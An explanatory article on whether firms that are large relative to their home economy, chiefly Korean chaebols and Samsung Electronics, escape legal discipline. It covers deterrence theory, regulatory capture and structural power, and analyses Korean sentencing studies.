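# Firm Size Relative to the Home State and the Power to Discipline

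## What it means for a firm to be large relative to its state

A firm is large relative to a state when it accounts for a substantial share of that state's output, jobs, exports, tax revenue or stock market value. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long asked whether this makes it harder for the state to punish the firm when it breaks the law. They have asked mostly about banks and industrial companies, but the question now also applies to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

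Suppose two firms each bribe an official to win a public contract. One employs 300 people in a country with 25 million workers. If a conviction drives it out of business, rivals take over its orders, most of its staff find other work, and few people outside its town notice. The other firm produces a tenth of the country's income. The same law applies to both, and the evidence against them may be equally strong, but a penalty that closed the second firm would cause a recession. Only evidence can show whether prosecutors, judges and ministers therefore go easier on the large firm, since a very large firm also attracts more scrutiny and can afford a bigger fine.

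### States and their tools

A firm's *home state* is the country where it has its headquarters and most of its political ties. In studies of the United States, it can also mean one of the fifty states. A *host state* is one where the firm does business but is not based. A firm can be large relative to its home state and small relative to a host. The Korean firm Samsung Electronics, for example, matters far more to Korea's economy than to Germany's, so Korean and German officials face different choices in dealing with it.

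To *discipline* a firm is to impose a sanction severe enough that the firm or its leaders would rather have obeyed the law. A fine smaller than the profit from the offence does not meet this definition, because a firm that foresees such a fine still does better by offending.

States can discipline a firm in several ways. Courts and regulators can impose fines, which take money from shareholders but leave the business running. A criminal conviction adds a record, which under other laws may bar the firm from public contracts or lead to the loss of a licence. Prosecutors can charge individual managers or owners, who then risk prison while the firm keeps operating. A regulator can withdraw a licence or narrow it, for instance by forbidding a bank to take new customers. Authorities can install a monitor, an outsider (often a lawyer) paid by the firm to report on whether it keeps its promises.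 The most drastic tool is break-up, in which a court or competition authority makes the firm sell or split off parts of itself.

Several of these tools also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as workers, customers, creditors and suppliers. Lawyers call this harm *collateral consequences*, and prosecutors in the United States often cite it when they settle with a company instead of convicting it. If the firm pleads guilty, it admits the crime in court, a judge sentences it, and it has a conviction. Under a *deferred prosecution agreement* (DPA), prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it after a set period, usually two or three years, if the firm pays a penalty and meets other terms. If it breaks them, prosecutors can go ahead with the charge. Under a *non-prosecution agreement* (NPA), prosecutors agree not to file a charge as long as the firm meets the terms, so there is normally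 no court case for a judge to oversee. The firm can pay the same amount in all three cases, but a DPA or an NPA lets it avoid a conviction and the consequences that follow automatically from one.

Courts can similarly soften punishment for individuals with a *suspended sentence*, a prison term that the convicted person serves only if he or she offends again within a set period. Korean judges may suspend a term only if it is three years or shorter, and the set period runs from one to five years. An extra six months on a three-year sentence can therefore decide whether an executive goes to prison.

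### Five measures of relative size

Value added is the measure closest to what people usually mean by a firm's share of the economy. It is the value of what a firm produces minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. A country's GDP is roughly the sum of all producers' value added, so a firm's value added divided by GDP approximates the share of national income that would be lost if the firm stopped operating and nothing replaced it.

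The other measures show which groups would be hurt by losing the firm. Jobs matter to voters and local politicians, but a firm's payroll omits its suppliers' workers. Exports bring in the foreign currency a country uses to pay for its imports. Tax revenue is the treasury's direct stake, and it varies with profit, since a firm that makes a loss may owe no corporate tax. A firm's share of the stock market indicates how much pension funds and other savers depend on it, but that share reflects investors' expectations, and foreigners may own much of the stock.

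These measures can diverge widely in Korea because *chaebols*, large groups of companies each controlled by one family, make up so much of its economy. OECD's *Reforming the large business groups to promote productivity and inclusion in Korea* (2018) describes each group as many legally independent firms in unrelated industries, held together by the stakes they own in one another. In a simplified version of its example, the family owns 25% of company A, A owns 40% of company B, and B owns 25% of company D. The family's claim on D's profits is 25% × 40% × 25%, or 2.5%, yet it can steer D through the chain because a 25% block may be enough to sway D's board. In the four largest groups in 2017, the families held 2.0% of the shares and affiliated companies held another 48.6%. A fine on a chaebol company thus falls mostly on other shareholders, which makes prosecuting individuals more important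 in Korea than it might be elsewhere.

How large South Korea's chaebols appear depends on the measure. The 30 largest groups made 32% of national sales in 2015 but provided only 2.7% of employment in 2017. The four largest accounted for nearly half of the stock market's value in 2017. The OECD had value-added figures for individual companies but not for groups. In 2013, the ten largest companies produced just over 7% of GDP and the 50 largest nearly 12%.

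### Why sales divided by GDP misleads

The most popular measure of a firm's size relative to its state is its sales divided by the country's GDP. TriplePundit, a business news site, reported that Korea's ten largest conglomerates "generate about 80%" of the country's GDP, and Samsung alone almost 20%. Such figures are a bad measure because sales and GDP are different kinds of quantity.

Suppose an economy has three firms. A wafer maker, which buys nothing from other firms, sells wafers for 40. A chip maker turns the wafers into chips, which it sells for 100. A phone maker puts the chips into phones, which it sells to consumers for 150.

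| Firm | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added | Sales ÷ GDP | Value added ÷ GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maker | 40 | 0 | 40 | 27% | 27% |
| Chip maker | 100 | 40 | 60 | 67% | 40% |
| Phone maker | 150 | 100 | 50 | 100% | 33% |
| Total | 290 | 140 | 150 | 193% | 100% |

GDP is 150, the value of the finished phones. The phone maker's sales equal all of GDP, although the firm contributed a third of it. The firms' sales-to-GDP ratios add up to 193%, so they cannot be shares of GDP. The error from treating them as shares grows if one family owns both the chip maker and the phone maker, because the group's combined sales of 250, or 167% of GDP, count the chips twice. It also grows if the phone maker opens a factory abroad that buys its parts there and sells another 150 of phones there, because the firm's worldwide sales double to 300 while home GDP stays at 150.

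Feenstra (1997), in *Business Groups in South Korea and Taiwan*, compares both the sales and the value added of 44 Korean groups with GDP in 1989, excluding the groups' financial firms. Their sales were $151.4 billion, or 69% of Korea's GDP of $219.5 billion, but their value added was only $32.2 billion, or about 15%. Part of the gap came from trade inside the groups. On a sales-weighted average, groups made 22.1% of their sales to their own members, and Samsung made 31.9%. In 2026, Korea's Fair Trade Commission found that sister firms still bought 35% of what the domestic affiliates of 102 large groups sold, according to 양 (2026), in *대기업 국내 계열사 매출 35%가 내부거래…상표권 사용료도 5년째 증가*.

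If the ten groups in the 80% claim added value at the rate Feenstra found, 21.2% of sales, their share of GDP would be about 17%. This conversion is rough, since the rate comes from a different year and a wider set of groups, but 17% fits the OECD's company figures far better than 80% does.

Some press reports mistakenly compare sales with GDP, which measures value added. The Korea Times' *Korea's top 4 conglomerates take up 40% of GDP in 2023* (2024) took its headline from a lawmaker's comparison of four groups' sales, 980.5 trillion won, with GDP. SamMobile, a site about Samsung products, compared the Samsung group's 2024 sales of 331 trillion won with GDP and arrived at 13%. The research firm CEO Score calculates a related figure for large companies, their "economic contribution", which was 177 trillion won for Samsung Electronics in 2025. NewsTomato's *100대 기업 경제기여액 1731조…삼성전자 1위* (2026)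 lists payments to suppliers among its components, so it is not value added either.

Multiplying the sales ratio by a standard factor does not correct it either, because value added as a share of output varies by industry and year. In the Bank of Korea's input-output tables, which trace what each industry buys from the others, value added was 42.0% of output across the whole economy in 2024. In semiconductors it was 50.3%, up from 18.9% a year earlier (홍, 2026, *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락*). When chip prices rise, the same factory with the same inputs adds much more value, and the chip industry's sales become a less misleading guide to its weight in the economy.

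### Samsung Electronics on several measures

That price effect has transformed Samsung Electronics, the largest company in the Samsung group, whose leaders have stood trial. Its exports reached $200.9 billion between July 2025 and June 2026 (The Korea Herald, *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom*, 2026). Korea's total exports were $318.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 72.3% from a year earlier (Jun, *Korea's export boom masks widening gap between large, small firms*, 2026), which implies about $185 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If exports in the quarters in between fell within that range, Samsung Electronics accounted for between 18% and 27% of Korea's exports over those 12 months. The ten largest exporters' share was 60.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 40.5% a year earlier.

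The company's accounts allow a rough estimate of its value added as a share of GDP. The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks down 3% late Thursday morning* (2026) reports revenue of 195.25 trillion won and an operating profit of 107.44 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026. Operating profit is one component of value added, alongside wages and depreciation. SamMobile's 13% implies a GDP of about 2,550 trillion won in 2024, or some 640 trillion a quarter, so operating profit alone is 17% of quarterly GDP.

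But the economy is bigger in 2026. The Bank of Korea said that information technology manufacturing, which includes chips, had grown from 9% of the economy in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026 (홍, 2026, *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"*). Even if nothing else had grown, that shift would make the economy about 14% larger and bring the ratio down to around 15%. The true share is lower still because some profits arose in foreign subsidiaries, but higher because the ratio leaves out wages and depreciation. The estimate is loose, but a single company now probably has a larger share of Korean GDP than the ten largest companies together had in 2013. The Bank of Korea expects IT manufacturing's share to stay in the mid-teens even if chip prices fall.

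Samsung Electronics is small relative to Korea when measured by employment. Samsung and SK hynix together had 165,000 staff in the first half of 2026, only 6% more than three years earlier, while their combined sales had grown about 3.2-fold, according to a Bank of Korea study summarised in *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (홍, 2026). Korea had the equivalent of 25.96 million full-time workers in 2024, so the two firms employ about 0.6% of the workforce.

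Ranking firms by market value gives yet another order. Jun (2026) reported in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom* that SK hynix ended Samsung's 25 years as Korea's most valuable listed company on 22 June 2026. SK hynix was then exporting about a third as much as Samsung. The KOSPI, Korea's main share index, closed at 9,114.55 that day. By the morning of 29 October it had fallen about 36%, to 5,831.34, although Samsung had just reported a record profit. Market value is therefore a poor measure of how much a state depends on a firm over the several years a prosecution can take.

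### Size and systemic importance

None of these measures shows whether a firm is *systemically important*, meaning that its sudden failure would seriously damage many others because they depend on it and cannot quickly replace it. A supermarket chain may have a large payroll, but if it fails, rivals can buy the shops and reopen them within months. A clearing house, which settles payments between banks, may employ only a few hundred people, but if it stopped for a day, the banks could not pay one another. Bank regulators build this distinction into their rules. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores the largest banks on five equally weighted categories, one for size and another for how hard it would be for other banks to take over their services.

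Industries differ in how soon a firm must be replaced and how long that takes. A bank's depositors need their money within hours. A government can usually find another construction company in a few months. A new memory chip plant takes years to build, and existing rivals have little spare capacity in a boom, so Samsung's customers abroad would struggle to replace it at present.

Samsung's links to Korean suppliers are weaker than its size suggests. The Bank of Korea study found that every 100 won of AI-related exports created 18.2 won of value added in the industries that supply the exporters, compared with an average of 34.0 won for Korea's five main export industries. If chip exports collapsed, Korea would lose a great deal of profit, pay and tax, but fewer domestic suppliers would fail than after an equal fall in exports from a typical large industry.

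Financial links can matter more than trade. Companies in the same chaebol used to guarantee one another's debts, so in the 1997 crisis one company's failure bankrupted others. By the end of 1999, 14 of the 30 largest groups of 1997 had gone bankrupt or entered debt restructuring, according to the OECD. The government nevertheless let Daewoo, the second-largest group, collapse in order to end the belief that some groups were too big to fail.

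Systemic importance also matters much more for some sanctions than for others. It is a reason for caution about withdrawing a licence or a conviction that would shut a firm out of its main markets. It is little reason to avoid a fine that the firm can easily pay. Samsung Electronics, for example, averaged more than a trillion won a day in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. It is also no reason to spare an executive, unless the firm could not run without that person.

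## Why relative size might weaken or strengthen enforcement

A firm can often guess which sanctions officials would be reluctant to impose. If it expects them to avoid sanctions that would close factories or block payments, it can take that into account when deciding whether to break the law. Economists have a standard way to work out when such a firm would still comply.

### The deterrence condition and the ceiling

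Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders weigh a crime as they weigh any other choice. They commit it if they expect it to leave them better off than the lawful things they could do with the same time and money. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to a simple condition. The law deters when

p × S > G

where p is the probability that the state catches and punishes the firm, S is the sanction expressed in money, and G is the gain from the offence.

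The condition lets a state make up for a lower probability of punishment with a more severe punishment. Detectives and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker showed that a government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, unless the offenders liked risk. This doesn't work if something stops the fine from rising. One obstacle Becker mentioned is that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high.

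*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes two limits on fines that apply to companies in particular. The first is the firm's wealth. If a firm worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and runs an 8% risk of punishment, only a fine of at least $12.5 million would deter it, and it cannot pay that much. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". The second is "overspill", his term for collateral consequences. A fine lowers the value of the firm's shares, then makes its debts riskier, and then may lead it to lay off workers or raise prices. Judges who foresee this tend to impose modest fines. After the American electrical equipment makers' price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was about 0.1% of its profit.

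Both limits cap the sanction at a ceiling, C. For a large firm, C is usually the largest sanction that officials would carry out after considering the collateral consequences. A state can deter an offence only if p × C is greater than G.

In a hypothetical case, a firm can gain 4 billion from an offence and faces a 50% chance of punishment, so the sanction has to exceed 8 billion to deter it. Officials will not impose more than 3 billion because they believe a larger sanction would set off mass layoffs, and the firm knows this. It therefore expects to lose 1.5 billion and come out 2.5 billion ahead. Better detection would not deter the firm, because even a certain penalty of 3 billion is less than the gain. If the ceiling were 6 billion, the chance of punishment would have to rise above two-thirds to deter it.

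A ceiling below the gain is an extreme assumption, because a firm that still has the 4 billion could return it without closing anything. Such a low ceiling makes sense only if the firm no longer has the money, for instance because it paid it out in dividends. Ceilings between the gain and the sanction needed for deterrence are more plausible.

Werle's *A microeconomic model of opportunistic financial crimes* (2015) includes a ceiling on fines in a formal model, and *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* (2019) develops the idea further. In the later article's example, a bank can earn $500 million from an illegal business and has a 10% chance of prosecution, so a fine would have to reach $5 billion to remove the expected profit. Regulators think that a $2 billion fine would endanger the financial system. Even a fine of that size would leave the bank with an expected profit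 of $300 million, because the expected fine would be only $200 million. A determined state could still deter the bank by raising the chance of prosecution above 25%.

A fine that takes all the wealth of Coffee's poor company ruins it and leaves its owners with nothing, whereas a bank protected by a ceiling pays its fine and remains financially healthy.

The ceiling can also lower the probability of punishment. Prosecutors depend heavily on firms to investigate themselves and hand over the results, and they offer smaller fines in return. In the illustrative model, a firm that has already offended expects to lose 1.5 billion if it keeps quiet, so it has a financial reason to confess only if the fine would be smaller than that. Without the ceiling, it would expect to lose 4 billion from an 8 billion sanction, so any fine below 4 billion would give it a reason to confess. Werle concludes that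 firms protected by the ceiling may have no reason to cooperate in good faith.

In March 2013, Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy.

The ceiling applies mainly to sanctions on the company, so Werle recommends that prosecutors charge individuals when a firm is too important to fine heavily. Another reason to look at individuals is that they make the decision to offend. Coffee imagined a middle manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target and a 40% chance of detection for breaking the law to meet it. That manager may offend even if the company's expected loss from the crime exceeds its expected gain. A larger fine on the company would change the manager's calculation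 only if it led the company to watch its staff more closely.

### When the size of the state matters

A firm's share of the economy is not by itself a reason for leniency. Suppose a sanction would make a firm close a plant with 10,000 workers. Those workers are 0.5% of the workforce in a country with 2 million workers and 0.01% in a country with 100 million, but 10,000 people lose their jobs in either case. Officials who gave each job loss the same weight, and saw the same benefit in punishing the firm, would set the same maximum sanction in both countries.

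Relative size might matter because a small economy has fewer other employers. Suppose that the 10,000 dismissed workers each earned 40,000 a year, and that they find similar work after three months in the large country but only after two years in the small one. They lose 100 million in pay in the large country and 800 million in the small one, so the same sanction causes eight times the loss. This effect depends on the labour market around the plant, so it can also occur in a remote region of a large country, and it may not occur in a small country whose workers commute across the border.

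The same loss may also do more harm to a government with a small budget. If the closure costs the treasury 1 billion a year, a government that spends 2,000 billion can borrow the money or drop its least useful programmes, while one that spends 20 billion loses 5% of its budget and may have to cut schools and hospitals.

Third, when a firm cheats foreign customers, punishing it protects foreigners, but any layoffs hit voters in the home state. Officials who answer only to those voters have little reason to accept the layoffs, so they may be too lenient. Even a tiny exporter can benefit from this imbalance, but it is linked to relative size because a firm can rarely grow to a tenth of a small economy without selling most of its output abroad. Prosecutors in a host state may be too harsh, because the victims are their own voters and the jobs are elsewhere.

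Size can affect the probability of punishment as well as its upper limit. getAbstract's *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, an interview with Coffee, attributes the lack of prison terms after the 2008 financial crisis mainly to a "logistical mismatch" between federal prosecutors and huge banks that spread each decision across a bureaucracy. This mismatch is an effect of the firm's absolute size, and it was a problem even for the richest government in the world. A small state, with fewer prosecutors, would presumably have the same problem with smaller firms.

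### Capture and the revolving door

The ceiling model assumes that officials want to punish and hold back out of concern for bystanders, but officials may not want to punish. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and the rules operate mainly for its benefit. An industry with enough political power would ask the state for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products and help with fixing prices.

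Stigler's main test concerned state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average railway journey was long, which meant trucks competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway.

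Later writers named this idea *regulatory capture*. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article does not use the phrase. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about competition and politics, traces the idea's logic to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers with a lot at stake find it easier to organise than millions of consumers who each lose a little. A firm that dominates its home economy does not need to organise with others, because it can pay for the lobbying itself and keep most of the benefit.

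But Stigler's own data give a reason to doubt that political favours go mainly to the largest firms. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms typically have more influence in politics than in the market.

The theory also claims too much. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman restated the thesis in less absolute terms. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many small banks out of business. Large banks benefited, but that doesn't prove they had captured lawmakers or regulators.

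Stigler was writing about rules. Applying his idea to punishment requires the further inference that captured officials would open fewer investigations, accept weaker evidence of reform and ask for smaller penalties. Because this leniency would not depend on concern for workers, officials would be just as reluctant to fine a firm that could easily pay, or to charge its owner.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, connects capture to growth. An interest group's power depends on how many votes it can reach through its staff and suppliers, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Market power does not translate proportionally into these resources. A company with huge profits and few employees has money but reaches few votes through its staff, and Callander suggests keeping the richest parts of an industry separate from the parts with many jobs. Callander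 worries that an industry may become strong enough to stop regulators from acting before they learn what harm a new technology does. If this is right, a sanction that officials could impose on a young firm may be politically impossible ten years later.

The *revolving door*, the movement of people between public office and the firms they oversaw, gives officials a personal stake in how they treat those firms. ProMarket lists jobs after office among the rewards that an industry can offer. In a small state, the largest firm may be the best-paying employer of former officials, followed by its lawyers and bankers. Judges can face the same temptation, as in Korea, where some later join private law firms. The prospect of a job can also strengthen enforcement, since a prosecutor who wants to join a leading law firm may try to impress it by winning a difficult case against a powerful defendant.

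### Structural power

Officials may go easy on a firm that has neither lobbied them nor offered them anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position of business" in *Politics and Markets* (1977), and "The Market as Prison" (1982) argues that the market itself restricts what governments can do. As Farrelly (2007) explains the later article, a government cannot order owners to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If a reform makes investment less attractive, unemployment follows without any business leader planning it as a reprisal. Officials foresee this and drop the reform.

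This *structural power* leaves few traces, because there may be no meeting, payment or threat to discover. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to the German state of Brandenburg, whose social democratic government had dealings with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory there. Tesla is not based in Brandenburg, but a host state can defer to a firm for the same reasons as a home state.

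Officials can also misjudge how investors will react, and a mistaken fear restrains them as much as an accurate one. Lindblom's argument fits policies that lower profits for business in general, such as a higher minimum wage, better than it fits the punishment of one offender. When a court convicts an owner of stealing from a company, the company's other shareholders may feel safer, and honest rivals may invest more. Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* studies cases from the United States and Britain in which business failed to get the policies it wanted, and asks when its power breaks down. Structural power is thus better understood as a varying pressure than as a fixed property of large firms.

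### The threat to leave

A firm can make the danger explicit by threatening to close plants or move its headquarters. In a hypothetical criminal case described by Coffee, a judge plans a $25 million fine, and the company tells politicians, union officials and community leaders that it may have to close its plants in their towns. The judge soon faces letters, editorials and calls from members of Congress. American regulators had already met this sort of pressure in a 1979 case, when a plant closure that put 1,500 people out of work was decisive in making the Federal Trade Commission accept an outcome it had gone to court to prevent.

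Economists reasonably reply that once a firm has paid a fine, it cannot recover the money by leaving. A plant that was profitable before the fine is still profitable afterwards, so closing it would add to the loss. Coffee answered that many firms keep weak operations going in good years and cut them in a crisis, and that lenders may refuse credit to a recently convicted company, leaving it short of money even for sound projects.

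A firm's threat to move abroad is more believable if it expects further sanctions or stricter rules, since moving can avoid those. Moving is a poor way to escape punishment for a past offence, because the old home state can usually still prosecute conduct that took place on its territory. The threat is also more believable if the firm would leave little behind. A holding company can change its registered address in months, but a chip maker cannot take its plants with it. The chip maker can still build its next plant abroad, so officials may worry more about losing future investment than existing jobs.

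### National champions

Some governments build up a firm, called a *national champion*, to compete abroad, through subsidies, public orders or permission to buy its rivals. The idea has no single author; it comes from industrial policy and predates the debate about corporate punishment. A government that has spent years promoting such a firm has reasons to protect it regardless of how many people it employs. The firm may supply the army or control a technology that the government does not want to buy from abroad, and its conviction would embarrass the ministers who backed it.

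Werle gives examples of governments that interceded with American prosecutors on behalf of their banks. The British finance minister, George Osborne, and Britain's financial regulator interceded for HSBC over money laundering, and French officials interceded for BNP Paribas over sanctions violations. The French warned that a heavy penalty could restrict credit in France and force a bailout, but BNP Paribas still had to plead guilty and pay $8.9 billion. These cases show how highly a home government may value a firm, though not how its own prosecutors would have treated it.

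When a state buys from a firm, a conviction that bars the firm from public contracts also deprives the state of a supplier. According to Werle, prosecutors take care to avoid such penalties for defence, aerospace, energy and logistics companies. After the accounting firm KPMG settled a case over illegal tax shelters, the Justice Department kept it as its own auditor. During the negotiations, KPMG had argued that only four big accounting firms were left, too few for one of them to fail, which is an argument about systemic importance rather than size.

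A government can favour a firm and still discipline its managers. If it depends on a national champion, it suffers when the managers loot the firm or ruin its reputation abroad, so it may want them removed.

### Why a large firm might face tougher enforcement

Visibility is the most obvious disadvantage of size. Journalists, investors, employees and foreign regulators all watch a dominant firm, and an offence that would pass unnoticed in a small company can become a national scandal. This raises p in the deterrence condition, though not for every offence. Coffee observed that price-fixing tends to come to light because many people in many firms know about it, whereas a violation inside one firm is easier to hide. A monopolist needs no partners to raise prices, so fewer people may be able to expose it.

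Coffee's wealth limit rises with firm size, so a state can fine a very large firm an amount that would bankrupt its suppliers. A very profitable company can pay billions without laying anyone off. The wealth and political limits suggest that fines may deter mid-sized firms best, because small firms run out of money and some very large firms reach the political limit. However, a big firm with high profits, few workers and capable rivals reaches neither limit.

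Public anger can make a firm's prominence a political liability. Callander counts public sympathy among the sources of political power, so a firm that voters dislike has less power. Stigler accepted that the state sometimes imposes special burdens on an industry, and gave the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as examples. In a country where one family or company seems to own everything, a candidate may gain more votes by promising to punish it than by defending it.

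Braithwaite and Geis argue in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* that corporate crime is more feasible to control than ordinary crime. In their view, deterrence and public disgrace can succeed against companies, even though both had been discredited as remedies for ordinary crime. A dominant firm with a valuable brand has more to lose from disgrace than a little-known company.

Finally, prosecutors gain more from a famous defendant. A billion-dollar settlement brings far more publicity and government revenue than a small bribery case. This incentive favours large payments, which may not discipline the firm. Werle warns that prosecutors can take political credit for a settlement without investigating far enough to charge a manager.

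### What each explanation predicts

These explanations would leave different patterns in the evidence. For each one, the table gives the expected pattern and a finding that would count against it.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral consequences | Leniency rises with local jobs and the difficulty of replacing the firm, and vanishes when a sanction spares workers | Courts also go easy on owners whose imprisonment would cost no jobs |
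| Victims abroad | Leniency at home for harm done to foreigners | Equal leniency when the victims are local |
| Capture and the revolving door | Leniency follows contacts and career ties, and extends to harmless fines and to individuals | Officials with no ties to the firm are just as lenient |
| Structural power | Leniency rises with expected investment, even without lobbying, and grows in recessions | Penalties stay the same when unemployment rises |
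| Threat to leave | Leniency for firms that can move cheaply | Equal leniency for mines, ports and other fixed businesses |
| National champion | Leniency for strategic firms, including small employers, at home but not abroad | Foreign prosecutors are equally lenient |
| Visibility, wealth and public anger | More investigations and larger fines for dominant firms, especially before elections | Dominant firms face fewer cases than others with similar conduct |

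Some of the rows overlap. Leniency at home but not abroad would fit national-champion policy, capture or concern for local jobs, because none of these gives a foreign prosecutor a reason to be lenient. The treatment of individual executives distinguishes the explanations better. If officials hold back only to protect workers, we would expect them to punish executives equally for similar crimes, whatever the size of the firm. Leniency towards executives whom the firm could replace suggests capture or favouritism.

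Firms that are large by one measure and small by another also help show why officials are lenient. Samsung Electronics accounts for a large share of South Korea's exports but a small share of its jobs, so it should receive little leniency if officials care mainly about employment and a good deal if they care about export earnings or national prestige.

A large firm may also receive a lighter penalty for reasons unrelated to its importance to the state. Large firms hire better lawyers, and some cooperate more or have better compliance departments, which the law deliberately rewards. Prosecutors may also settle the strongest cases against large firms before trial, leaving courts with the weaker ones. A convincing study therefore has to compare defendants with similar offences, evidence and conduct, or find a change in a firm's importance that was unrelated to its crime.

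## Sentencing statistics from Korean courts

If the Korean justice system treats people from large business groups more leniently, court records should show it. According to the legal guide Chambers' *White-Collar Crime 2025* (2025), Korean law doesn't recognise deferred prosecution, non-prosecution or plea agreements. Prosecutors therefore can't settle their strongest cases before trial, as American prosecutors can. They may decline to charge someone, but a judge has to decide any case they do charge.

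Most of the research concerns two offences, embezzlement and breach of trust (also called breach of fiduciary duty). Embezzlement is taking property that one holds for someone else. Breach of trust is harming a person or company whose affairs one manages, to benefit oneself or a third party. A chairman who makes a healthy company lend to a failing sister company, knowing that it will never repay, may commit breach of trust without personally taking any money.

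### A sample of 252 offenders

Choi, Kang and Lee (2018), in *What Constitutes “Too Big to Jail?”*, collected the sentences of 252 convicted corporate offenders from news articles, court decisions and electronic legal sources. The offenders committed their crimes between 1993 and 2006 and were judged between 2000 and 2007. Most were guilty of illegal self-dealing, in which the person who controls a company stands on both sides of a transaction. These convictions were common because prosecutors pursued self-dealing vigorously after the 1997 financial crisis.

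The researchers compared defendants connected to a chaebol with other defendants, controlling for the quality of the defence lawyers and other factors that affect sentences. Judges suspended the prison terms of chaebol defendants 9.9% more often. Chaebol defendants were also 26.6% less likely to be held in custody before trial, and those who went to prison had terms 19 months shorter. The percentages are probably percentage points, as is usual in this kind of analysis. If so, and if judges suspended the terms of 60 out of 100 ordinary defendants, they would have suspended about 70 out of 100 for chaebol defendants whose cases matched on these factors.

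The 19 months are harder to explain than they seem. If judges readily suspended the sentences of chaebol defendants, only the worst chaebol offenders should have gone to prison, and their terms should have been longer than average. Either judges were also lenient in setting the length of prison terms, or the chaebol offenders' crimes were milder in ways the controls missed.

The custody gap is the largest of the three, but part of it may have an innocent explanation. Korean judges can order custody for suspects who might flee or destroy evidence. A chairman with a family, a famous face and a company in Seoul is unlikely to flee, but also has more employees than most suspects to help destroy evidence.

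Drawing cases from news reports may also have skewed the sample. Even a fairly minor offence by a chaebol executive is national news, while managers of small companies make the news mainly when they ruin the company or steal a very large sum. The non-chaebol defendants may therefore have committed worse crimes on average and deserved longer sentences. Controlling for the seriousness of the crime helps only if the records describe the crimes well.

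### The ten largest groups and the smaller ones

Choi, Kang and Lee base their conclusion that courts are more lenient toward larger chaebols partly on a comparison among chaebols. In this part of their analysis, the gap in suspended sentences between chaebol and other defendants was 10.1% overall, 11.2% for the ten largest groups and 8.7% for smaller chaebols.

A difference of 2.5 points between two groups of defendants this small is very weak evidence. If half of the 252 offenders, 126 people, had chaebol ties, and 70 of them belonged to the ten largest groups, then 2.5 points is fewer than two people, and different rulings in two cases could have erased the difference.

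Even with the most favourable split of the sample, the difference between the two figures would not be statistically distinguishable from zero. If all 252 offenders had come from chaebols, half from the ten largest and half from smaller ones, and judges had suspended three-quarters of the sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 points in favour of the smaller groups to 13 points in favour of the larger ones. To distinguish a true difference of 2.5 points from zero, a study would need some 2,300 defendants in each group. Controls can make an estimate more precise, but rarely by that much. The two figures are compatible with leniency that rises with chaebol size, stays the same, or falls slightly.

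The same calculation gives more support to the study's main results. With 126 defendants on each side, a gap of 9.9 points would be about 1.8 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The custody gap of 26.6 points would be more than four standard errors.

The study's remaining evidence on size is the gap between chaebol defendants and everyone else. Chaebols are larger than other firms, but they also have family owners, expensive lawyers and dozens of affiliates that trade with one another, and any of these could affect a sentence. A better test would use a continuous measure of size, such as the group's value added as a share of GDP, because counting the ten largest groups as one category puts Samsung together with groups many times smaller.

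### None of 28, against 19 of 50

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Too big to jail?*, had already studied a narrower group, managers of listed companies charged with embezzlement or breach of trust between 2004 and 2008. The sample had 84 indictments and 78 convictions. Sangin Park, an economist at Seoul National University, writes in ProMarket that courts in this sample sent none of the 28 managers from large business groups to prison, but 19 of the 50 from other companies. Park calls these managers "charged", but the two groups add up to the number of convictions, so the counts probably cover only the convicted.

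Luck can't plausibly explain this result. If group membership had made no difference, the probability that all 19 prisoners came from the other 50 managers would be about 1 in 22,000. The true probability is higher because the 78 sentences were not all separate decisions. For example, the chairman and vice-chairman of the Doosan group received identical suspended sentences. Zero prison terms among the 28 group defendants is also compatible with a true imprisonment rate of up to about 10%.

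The gap is 38 points, nearly four times the 2018 estimate, although both studies cover trials from the mid-2000s and share several authors. The main reason is probably that the 38 points come from a raw count, which does not adjust for how much each manager stole, whether the money was returned or who argued the case. The 2018 estimate compares defendants whose cases were similar in the respects the researchers could measure.

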